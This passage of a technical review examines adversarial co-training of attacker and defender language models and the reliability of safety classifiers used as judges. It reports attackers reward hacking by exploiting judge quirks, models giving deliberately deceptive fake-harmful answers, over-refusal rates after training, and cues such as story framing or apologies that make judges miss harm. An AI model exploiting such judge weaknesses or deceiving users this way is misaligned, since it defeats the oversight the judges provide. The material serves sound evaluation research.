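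These two arguments make it unlikely that errors specific to WildGuard explain the gains. They do much less to rule out errors that judges share, and different classifiers often miss the same harmful responses. If a model had learned to produce such responses, both judges would rate it safe.

The evidence from adaptive attacks is also uneven. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 88% of 50 harmful requests before training and 80% afterwards, a difference of four requests. GPT-4o scored this test, and its predecessor GPT-4 had labelled the responses in WildGuard's training data, so GPT-4o and WildGuard may share some errors.

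The third argument is that four benchmarks have predefined labels and don't depend on a guard model, but those labels describe only the prompts. Each new response still has to be classified as refusing or complying, and according to the paper's appendix, a harmfulness or refusal classifier does this. The claim that Self-RedTeam improves on all four benchmarks is also slightly wrong. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the ordinary Llama model's rate of safe responses fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

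A rival team's retest gives better evidence. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested the released Qwen2.5-7B version of Self-RedTeam with GPT-4o as the judge and confirmed a large improvement on HarmBench, where attack success fell from 31.6% to 16.8%.

The retest showed no improvement on DAN, a set of prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. The rate was 36.3% before and after training, while Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. Under PAIR, the rate fell from 45.0% to 37.2%, a smaller gain than in the original paper. Differences in the test set-up may explain part of this, but the results suggest that the size of Self-RedTeam's safety gain depends on who measures it. None of these checks had people read a sample of the responses that the training judge had passed, which would be the most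 direct way to find errors that all the judges share.

### AdvGame: separate models and a judge that compares

Paulus and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam as a baseline for their method, AdvGame. AdvGame trains the attacker and the defender as separate models, among other changes to the game. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that sharing one set of parameters mixes up the two objectives.

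The judge is a prompted general model, Qwen2.5-32B for the Qwen experiments and a 70-billion-parameter Llama for the Llama ones. It compares two responses and picks the better one, because language models are more reliable at comparing than at giving absolute scores. For each seed:

1. The attacker writes two versions of the prompt.
2. The defender writes two responses to each version.
3. The judge picks the better response in each pair, and the defender learns from these choices with DPO.
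4. The judge compares the two winning responses from the attacker's point of view, and the attacker learns which of its prompts worked better.

The judge ranks the more helpful response higher when the seed is benign, and the better *deflection* higher when the seed is harmful. A deflection gives safe information on a related subject. The Qwen Team's hybrid reward also favors deflection.

The attacker's reward is not the exact opposite of the defender's. If it were, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, because gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for a compliant answer to a harmful seed and for a deflection of a benign one. The following scores, which are invented, show the difference for a harmful seed:

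| Defender's response | Defender's score | Attacker's score if exactly opposite | Attacker's score in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe alternative | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the attacker's score is the opposite of the defender's, the attacker gets as much reward for provoking gibberish as for provoking a harmful answer, and gibberish is probably easier to provoke. The defender would then mostly learn to resist confusion. AdvGame gives the attacker no reward for gibberish.

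The criticism applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. WildGuard would probably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, so after a harmful prompt the attacker would get 0. That is more than the −2 it gets for a refusal but less than the +2 it gets for a harmful answer. After a benign prompt, the attacker would get the same penalty for gibberish as for a good answer.

In tests by Paulus and colleagues, AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam on most measures. GPT-4o judged harmfulness. All figures except the Arena-Hard scores are percentages.

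| Model and training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Benign prompts answered | Arena-Hard (quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
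| AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

The benign prompts here come from WildJailbreak and resemble attacks. The Llama model trained with AdvGame failed to answer 30% of them, far more than the "slightly decreased compliance" the paper describes. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, its compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so the over-refusal seems concentrated on prompts with elaborate disguises.

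AdvGame also did well against adaptive attacks in readable language. Training reduced the success rate of one such attack, PAIR, against the Qwen model from 45.0% to 7.2%. AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, an attack that adds unreadable strings of characters. GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. The researchers had deliberately left such attacks out of AdvGame's training.

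The comparison doesn't isolate the design of the game. AdvGame used a much larger judge, and its training budget was up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Self-RedTeam's experiments took two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type, so at most 16 GPU-hours. The tests in which Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time, on Qwen2.5-7B, are more informative:

| Version | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Arena-Hard |
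|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| Latest models write the training text | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

In the last version, the current models generate the prompts and responses. The full method instead generates them using a moving average of each model's parameters, which makes training more stable.

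Attack success on HarmBench tripled when the same judge scored responses one at a time. Validation rewards during that run looked better than in the full method, although the final model was less safe. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign that separate scores are easier to exploit. They add that the reward curves came from different judges and that a better reward model might change the result.

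Training the defender against an attacker that never improved worked surprisingly well. Attack success on WildJailbreak was twice as high as with an improving attacker but still far below the original 69.6%, and attack success on HarmBench hardly changed. Together with the defender-only results for Self-RedTeam, this suggests that a good judge and stable training account for more of the gain than competition between the attacker and defender does.

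Comparing responses has its own weakness, because it ranks them without showing whether either is safe. If both responses are harmful, the judge still picks one, and the defender learns to prefer it. Comparison also doesn't help when the judge fails to detect the harm in either response.

It is also unclear which training algorithm works best. A version of AdvGame that used GRPO with separate scores was unstable and less safe, but *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses GRPO with several reward signals, modified advantage normalisation and staged training.

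### One model or two

AdvGame's experiments don't test the claim that the attacker and defender should be separate, since every version uses two models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, did test it and reached the opposite conclusion. In their method, Safety Self-Play, one model plays both roles and a prompted language model gives each response a harm score from 1 to 5:

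attacker's reward = (score − 1) / 4

defender's reward = (5 − score) / 4

The two always add up to 1. The method also stores failures, such as attacks that got through, and replays the hardest and least practised ones until the model handles them. The replay addresses the forgetting that *DACE* describes.

On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR succeeded 2.4% of the time against the single-model version and 6.9% against a version with separate models. Without the replay, the rate was 5.5%. The gap between one model and two was similar for most other attacks. It may exist because a model that learns to write attacks also learns to recognise them. But the result comes from one set-up with exactly opposed rewards, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for AdvGame.

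These low rates warrant some caution because Wang and colleagues tested their models with the same scoring method that had supplied the rewards, counting a score of 3 or more as a successful attack. Success rates from different papers are also not comparable. Wang and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded 80.4% of the time against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, while Paulus and colleagues report 45.0% and Liu and colleagues report 30.5%.

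Safety Self-Play trained on 5,000 harmful goals and no benign prompts, which should encourage blanket refusal. In a test of over-refusal, the trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of safe prompts, a lower rate than with four other defences. The paper gives no rate for the undefended model, so it is unclear whether training made over-refusal worse.

### Winning without the intended harm

An attacker can earn a high reward without getting the defender to comply with the seed request. It can switch to an easier harmful subject, as in the early game by Zheng and colleagues, or write a prompt whose harmless answer the judge misclassifies as harmful.

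Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, show this happening with Qwen3Guard as the judge. Their attacker earned the tiered reward in reverse, from 0 for a safe response to 1 for an unsafe one. During training, its reward kept rising while its prompts gradually lost the intent of the original requests. In one example, the seed asked for someone's social security number, but the attacker's prompt contained only rules for formatting a response. The researchers think the attacker learned to exploit quirks of Qwen3Guard. A defender trained against such prompts would learn little about protecting private information.

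Their solution is an intent check that comes before the judge:

attacker's reward = judge's score if similarity(rewritten prompt, seed) > threshold, otherwise 0

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the check measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Some earlier methods compared the seed with the final response, which had to be generated first. Checking the prompt instead avoids that step. According to the paper's main text, an appendix proves the check valid, but the appendix offers only a "local theoretical motivation", which assumes that small changes in a prompt's meaning lead to similar changes in the response.

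Each kind of intent check leaves a different gap:

| Method | What the check requires | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | WildGuard gives the prompt the same harmful or benign label as the seed | A harmful prompt on a different subject |
| AdvGame | A language model finds that the prompt keeps the seed's meaning | Prompts that mislead that model |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | The prompt's embedding is close enough to the seed's | A harmless prompt on the same subject |

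A check can also be too strict. A good disguise may be worded quite differently from the original request, so a similarity threshold could reject some of the most realistic attacks. Self-RedTeam penalises any disguise that makes WildGuard mistake a harmful prompt for a benign one, even though such a disguise would be useful to a real attacker.

The defender also needs a safeguard against refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues leave the chatbot unchanged and train a small separate model to write a safety instruction in front of each prompt. When they trained this model only on harmful requests, it could learn to write a generic refusal instruction for every prompt. They therefore added school mathematics problems, with a reward for correct and concise answers. This prevents blanket refusal, but mathematics problems look nothing like questions about medication or self-defence, so the defender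 could still learn to refuse those.

The researchers also checked the trained attacker with a second judge, GPT-4.1. Its average success rate across five target models was 92.8% according to Qwen3Guard and 86.3% according to GPT-4.1. The gap was much larger for some attacks that were not trained against Qwen3Guard. ActorAttack, for example, scored 75.4% with Qwen3Guard and 40.9% with GPT-4.1. So there is no sign that the trained attacker exploited Qwen3Guard more than other attacks do by accident, which suggests that the intent check worked.

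## How often classifiers agree with human labels

The quality of a classifier's verdicts limits how well training on them can work. Researchers usually test a classifier on public datasets of responses that people have labelled, and report its F1 score. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* covers seven such datasets. The table shows scores in percent for five of them and the average across all seven.

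| Classifier | XSTest | HarmBench | BeaverTails | WildGuard test set | SafeRLHF | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.8 | 84.5 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 45.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 88.9 | 83.3 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 42.5 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard | 94.7 | 86.3 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 64.2 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 92.1 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 78.9 | 70.5 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 93.7 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 77.3 | 64.2 | 82.4 |

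The Qwen Team reports an average of 83.9 for its own classifier, using whichever mode scored better on each dataset. A developer has to pick a mode without seeing the labels, so the table's separate averages for each mode are fairer. Choosing the better mode for each dataset hardly changes the average for responses, but it raises Qwen3Guard-8B's average for prompts from 86.2 in strict mode to 90.0.

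Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 but scores lower on six of the seven datasets. Both seem to lose most of their points by missing harm, since they rarely flag harmless prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that they reached 94.8% and 93.2% accuracy on PHTest, a test of over-refusal. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that the original Llama Guard missed an average of 58% of harmful responses across five public datasets. If 90% of the responses Llama Guard 3 flagged on SafeRLHF were harmful, an F1 score of 45.2 would mean that it caught only about 30% of the harmful responses.

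### Newer results

Scores have not risen much since. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports average scores on responses of 82.7 for its own small classifier, 82.4 for WildGuard and 84.1 for Qwen3Guard-8B. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights each dataset by its size, which gives BeaverTails and SafeRLHF more influence. Its classifier scored 81.6, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 81.3 in strict mode and 79.1 in loose mode, and WildGuard scored 77.9.

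The most recent comparison, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), comes from a company, Astroware AI. It reports an average of 83.6 on six datasets for a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters, equal to Qwen3Guard-8B and slightly ahead of Shieldstral's 82.5. But the company chose the classifier's thresholds on these same datasets and used its errors on them to design new training examples. When the thresholds were chosen on one half of each dataset and tested on the other half, the average was 83.3, but this check doesn't remove the advantage from the training examples.

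Size seems to matter little. ShieldGemma, a Google classifier with 27 billion parameters, averaged only 65.9 in the Qwen Team's tests.

A classifier with an F1 score in the low 80s still makes many errors. Across all six datasets, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5% of harmful responses and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 2% of responses were harmful, as in the earlier filtering example, only about one in ten flagged responses would be harmful. The share would probably be higher in practice, because safety datasets contain more borderline material than ordinary conversations do.

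### Why scores differ so much between datasets

Llama Guard 3 scores 84.5 on HarmBench and 45.2 on SafeRLHF. The share of harmful responses can't explain the gap, because Lenin and colleagues found similar shares in both, 50% in HarmBench and 55% in SafeRLHF.

Differences in content policy explain part of the gap. For example, Qwen3Guard's policy covers insults and other conduct that is unethical but legal, while Llama Guard 3's fourteen categories include no category that broad. If a dataset counts insults as harmful, Llama Guard 3 can apply its own policy correctly and still disagree with the human label.

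Whether Qwen3Guard scores higher in strict or loose mode depends on the dataset. On prompts from Aegis, an Nvidia dataset, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

The Qwen Team found less disagreement about responses than about prompts. The team suggests that some datasets label borderline requests as safe on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others label them as unsafe so that they are blocked before the model answers. On SafeRLHF responses, the two modes differ by 6.3 points, so strictness alone is unlikely to explain Llama Guard's 39-point gap.

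Papers may also use the same dataset name for different tests. *YuFeng-XGuard* gives WildGuard a score of 92.6 on SafeRLHF, while the Qwen Team's table gives it 64.2. Ji and colleagues, who created the dataset, found that Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of harmful responses with a precision of at least 87%, which implies an F1 score of 87 or more. The GuardReasoner paper gives the same classifier 51.6. That paper used 2,000 SafeRLHF responses and Lenin and colleagues used 5,978, so different subsets or labels are a likely cause of the discrepancies. Llama Guard 3's score of 45.2 may therefore depend heavily on which version of the test the Qwen Team ran.

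### Wrong labels and real mistakes

Some of the human labels are wrong. For the GuardReasoner paper, Liu and colleagues had three annotators relabel cases in which their classifier disagreed with a dataset's label. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner's F1 score on SafeRLHF rose from 70.0 to 80.2, and its average F1 score on responses rose from 81.2 to 87.0.

The test favoured GuardReasoner. Annotators reviewed only the labels that disagreed with its verdicts, not those that agreed but might also be wrong, so corrections could only raise its score. They also saw GuardReasoner's prediction and explanation, which may have swayed them.

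The effect on other classifiers is more informative, because nobody chose the corrections to suit them. With the corrected labels, Llama Guard 3's score on SafeRLHF rose only from 44.4 to 47.5, so label errors of this kind explain very little of its low score.

Lenin and colleagues sorted 3,107 benchmark errors made by an earlier version of their classifier. They attributed 66.6% to real mistakes by the classifier, 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors counted under two causes. They used their own policy to decide who was right, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate its own classifier's mistakes, so at least for this classifier, most of the errors were probably real mistakes.

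One cause of real mistakes is that a classifier may judge the prompt and largely ignore the response. Lenin and colleagues tested this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one stayed safe and the other became harmful partway through. Before corrective training, their classifier flagged only the harmful response in just 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged only the safe one. A classifier that used the responses but judged them badly would sometimes get a pair backwards, so this one was probably relying on the prompt. Its training data had encouraged this, since 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first word.

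Llama Guard has a similar weakness. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced the assistant's responses with a single space, which can't harm anyone, and asked the classifier to judge the response. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts but 16.4% after unsafe ones. In alignment training, a judge with this bias would penalise the safe answers to harmful requests that rewards such as the Qwen Team's hybrid formula are meant to encourage.

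Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. In one of Lenin and colleagues' early experiments, extra training raised accuracy on the pairs from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 score on the six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They think part of the improvement on the pairs was illusory, because different models had written the safe and unsafe responses and the classifier could have learned to recognise their styles.

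### Judging the output of attacks

Results on standard datasets may also say little about how a judge copes with responses to attacks, which often look unusual. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. The researchers used two attacks that the co-training studies also used, PAIR and GCG, and three others:

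- *Direct prompting* makes the request openly and samples many answers.
- *GCG-REINFORCE* is a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to improve the string of characters it adds to the request.
- *Best-of-N* makes random changes to the characters in the request and can try up to 10,000 times.

A judge called StrongREJECT scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only responses that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves, and paid annotators, who first had to pass a quiz, labelled another 4,272. Human labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid annotators' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

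Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The labels add up to 6,642, but the paper once gives the total as 6,442. It also says that 78% of the responses were harmful, but its counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses put the share at 22%. The lower figure must be right, because the paper also says that each step up the scale had fewer responses than the one before, so the top three levels could hold at most 60% of them.

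So people considered only about one in five of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged to be harmful.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of which were harmful. The judges were Llama Guard 3, Nvidia's Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier, which produced some of the attack success rates given earlier. Their average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

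A different threshold would not have helped much. On the Llama model's responses, JailJudge's area under the ROC curve (0.5 is random guessing) ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

### Correcting attack success rates

False alarms make attacks look more successful than they are. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision for that attack:

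corrected rate = reported rate × precision

If a judge classifies an attack as successful on 90% of requests, but only 22% of those classifications are correct, the corrected success rate is about 20%. In the paper's main example, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

False alarms inflate the measured success rate of Best-of-N attacks the most, because these attacks make so many attempts and an evaluation normally counts an attack as successful if the judge flags even one response. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack on a model that never writes anything harmful has a 63% chance of being counted as successful after 1,000 independent attempts, and a nearly 100% chance after 10,000.

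The correction is rough and can overcorrect. If the judge flags five responses to the same request and each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. The correction also ignores harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, which would raise the true success rate.

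Further optimisation didn't reliably make the responses more harmful, according to the human labels. The researchers suggest that attacks mainly break down a model's tendency to refuse, and that once it has stopped refusing, more optimisation adds little.

### Why more judges did not help

Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In this study, averaging the judges' scores still gave no clear relationship with the human ratings.

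The researchers also checked whether agreement between judges was a sign of accuracy. They measured agreement as follows, where p is the share of judges that call a response harmful:

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The score is 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split scores 0.19. For several of the 100 requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

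Another test measured a judge's accuracy on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on these responses, when it would have stayed about the same if the judges erred independently. A developer who used these judges as a panel would therefore be likely to get the same wrong answer from several of them, and their agreement would make it look more certain.

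The proposed benchmark consists of the 41 requests that the judges had assessed most accurately. Average accuracy on these requests was 70%, which is still low for the easiest cases. Some of the improvement probably comes from selecting requests by accuracy.

### How far the result extends

People in the study labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. The study therefore does not show that judges are close to guessing on responses in general. For example, if an attack produces 10,000 responses and 9,000 are refusals that every judge correctly passes, a judge that is 55% accurate on the other 1,000 is 95.5% accurate overall.

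A judge can score near 50% accuracy without its verdicts being random. On a set that is half harmful, a judge that flags everything scores exactly 50%. A judge that resembles StrongREJECT would flag most of what StrongREJECT had flagged, and so would score close to 50%.

Nobody reviewed the responses that StrongREJECT scored below 0.5, so the study also can't show how many of them were harmful or whether the other judges would have caught the harmful ones. The study didn't test WildGuard, Qwen3Guard or any classifier from 2026.

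Flagged responses are a small part of the total, but they matter in training because they lose reward. The study suggests that a judge can be highly accurate overall and still be unreliable on the responses that most affect what a model learns.

### Answers that sound harmful but don't work

A response can also comply with a harmful request but be useless, such as an invented chemical procedure or malicious code that doesn't run. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Mei and colleagues (2024) and Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that a large share of supposedly successful attacks produced invented or impractical instructions. Judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on whether the content contained real harmful knowledge.

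Some models seem to do this deliberately. Panfilov and colleagues (2025), also cited there, describe "strategic dishonesty", in which a model gives a deceptive answer that only sounds harmful. Safety classifiers mistake these answers for harmful ones, so an evaluation would record a successful attack even though the attacker got nothing useful.

Whether a classifier is wrong depends on the content policy. Suppose an assistant explains how to pick a neighbour's lock, but the method could never work. Annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* would call this harmful, because they were told to judge the model's intent and compliance and ignore technical accuracy. HaloGuard's policy is based on whether a response gives practical help with harm, so the same answer could count as safe. The Coin Flip annotators judged that 78% of the responses StrongREJECT flagged were not harmful. Technical errors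 in the responses can't explain this, because the annotators ignored accuracy. If the rule had also required working instructions, the share of correct flags could only have been lower.

For alignment training, it is probably better to penalise fake harmful instructions. A model that learned to give them would be deceiving its users, and one of the fakes might work. But a developer who wants to know how much real danger an attack creates needs someone with the relevant expertise to check the instructions, because training a classifier on safe and unsafe labels usually doesn't teach it to judge whether a synthesis route is chemically possible.

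### Calibration

When a developer uses the harm probability as a reward, the number itself matters as well as the verdict. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. It sorts verdicts into groups by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of verdicts × |accuracy − average confidence|)

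Suppose a judge gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 200 with 65% confidence, of which 60% are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of verdicts in each group, which is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5, or 13 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues tested the calibration of nine classifiers, most of them on both prompts and responses. They regard a calibration error above 10% as poor, and every classifier's average on responses exceeded that. In one test, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. Part of the measured error may come from policy differences, because a classifier that applies its own policy with high confidence looks overconfident when the dataset follows a different one.

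The researchers tried several corrections that need no retraining. *Temperature scaling* divides the raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If the scores differ by 5, the more likely label has a probability of 99.3%, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 92.4%. *Contextual calibration* estimates the classifier's bias toward one label from its output on blank text and corrects for it. The table gives the average calibration error on responses, in percent.

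| Classifier | No correction | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |
| WildGuard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Llama Guard | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |

Temperature scaling helped most classifiers a little, but it can't correct a wrong verdict because it doesn't change which of the two scores is higher. Contextual calibration made Llama Guard 3 much worse, probably because this classifier gives a blank exchange a 98.8% chance of being safe. Correcting for this bias multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 80 on every response.

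Later evidence is mixed. On responses about finance, medicine and law, *ExpGuard* measured a calibration error of 7.4% for Llama Guard 3 and 16.0% for WildGuard, so the same classifier can be well calibrated on one kind of text and badly on another. *Safety Reconstructed* found that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard classified well but did worse on the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, which both use the classifier's probabilities. The negative log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily, with a penalty of 4.6 for giving the correct label a probability of 1%, compared with 0.7 for giving it 50%.

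Reliability also depends on which model wrote the response. Liu and colleagues found that on responses to attacks, Llama Guard 3's F1 score ranged from 60.0 for text from Llama 2 to 91.2 for text from Starling, another chat model. Its calibration error ranged from 17% to 37% across ten models. Some models had few responses in the sample, so the extremes are uncertain. Still, a developer can't safely apply a threshold or a correction from a public benchmark to a new model. It would be better to have people label a few hundred of the new model's responses, and to repeat this as training changes how the model writes.

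## Which errors are systematic: style, dialect, language and topic

Two judges with the same accuracy can affect training very differently, depending on whether their mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a judge reverses one verdict in ten at random. Under the yes/no reward, harmless responses average 0.9 and harmful ones 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so the model learns more slowly, but it still learns to produce harmless responses.

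A biased classifier makes its mistakes on a recognisable kind of text, and the model can learn to write that kind. If the classifier passes harmful answers more often when they open with an apology, training will favour these answers until the model routinely opens with one.

Experiments on tasks with checkable answers support this distinction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that consistent errors can delay training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes models that began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English. It also notes that consistent errors act much like random noise when the model cannot exploit them.

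The choice of judge can change a model's behavior even when the written criteria stay the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions under several judges. Before training, 4% of its answers reached a 4,000-character limit. After training, the share was 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge and 97% with gpt-oss-120b.

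They also tested some remedies. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty halved the average length of answers without lowering their average score. Averaging two judges' scores gave a result between those from using each judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of responses on which the two judges disagreed most worked slightly better than using either judge alone.

### Stories and apologies

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a response changes a judge's verdict. They took 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as bullet points, as news and as a story. A human annotator then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had rarely changed whether a response was harmful.

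| Judge | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

There were only 50 harmful responses, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise represents 12 responses and WildGuard's 10-point rise represents five. The 24-point rise is hard to attribute to chance, but the smaller changes are less certain. Bullet points made every judge slightly more accurate.

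Three of the judges were more lenient towards stories in general. If the HarmBench classifier supplied a yes/no reward, telling a story would raise the average reward from 0.12 to 0.36 for harmful responses and from 0.78 to 0.86 for harmless ones. A model trained on this reward would therefore gain by telling stories whatever the user asked. Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberate manipulation can make some judges classify every harmful response in the test as harmless.

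Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how apologies affect the verdicts of 11 general models prompted to pick the safer of two responses. They added an apology to the start of a copy of each response and asked the judge to compare it with the original. The two versions are otherwise identical, so the right verdict is a tie. In one example, the chatbot apologises, says it can't respond, and then writes the requested tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory.

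GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy safer. That copy's share of wins minus its share of losses was 97 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 83 with GPT-4o. Command R favored the other copy by 49 points, and Command R Plus had almost no preference.

Judges rarely face near-identical pairs in practice, so the researchers also compared responses from two different models and added the apology to every response from one of them. This raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points. The order of the responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points, while longer wording made little difference.

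Refusals often begin with an apology, so these judges had probably learned to associate apologies with safety. Ordinary accuracy tests can hide this, because a judge that relies only on apologies will score well if most of the safe responses in the test set apologise. In this study, judges that agreed more closely with human labels were not reliably more resistant to such cues.

Judging each pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position. A panel of three models, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was more robust than most single judges, but apologies and response order still affected its judgments. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) proposes training judges on pairs that contain a misleading cue and rewarding them for choosing the better response despite it. The models in *Safer or Luckier?* date from 2023 and 2024 and were not dedicated safety classifiers,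 so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or to classifiers.

### The wording of the policy

A judge can also be sensitive to how a developer words the rules. *Reliable to Expressive* (Lim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested this on 520 human-labelled exchanges about finance, 60% of them unsafe, by changing only the rubric, the written criteria in the prompt. One rubric asked whether the response carried out a harmful behaviour, another whether it violated a stated policy, and the third whether it helped an attacker reach a malicious financial goal.

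Llama Guard 3's accuracy ranged from 59.6% to 84.2%. The paper also reports its recall, which makes it possible to work out the approximate error rates:

| Rubric | Accuracy | Missed harm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 75.0% | 27% | about 22% |
| Policy violation | 59.6% | 16% | about 77% |
| Malicious financial goal | 84.2% | 5% | about 32% |

Under the policy-violation rubric, the classifier flagged about three quarters of the safe responses, so training on those verdicts would penalize most safe responses. The rubrics cover somewhat different things, so a careful judge might change a few verdicts from one to another, but gpt-oss-safeguard's accuracy varied by only 2.4 points across them.

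The researchers, who work for the company Datumo, also tried to train a judge that was less sensitive to wording. They generated a separate rubric for each of about 27,000 examples and trained a 12-billion-parameter model on these alongside examples with fixed rubrics. Mixing the two kinds of example from the start widened the range in accuracy from 1.4 to 3.6 points. Starting with fixed rubrics and gradually adding the generated ones narrowed it to 0.8 points.

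On 520 exchanges, the difference between 1.4 and 0.8 points is only three or four verdicts. Without this training, gpt-oss-20B also had a range of 1.4 points. The staged method was one to three points more accurate than training on fixed rubrics alone, which is somewhat better evidence that it helped.

### Dialect

Older toxicity classifiers, which score how abusive a text is, had a well-documented bias against African American English. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review this work in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this dialect. The human labels were part of the cause, because annotators called fewer of the tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect.

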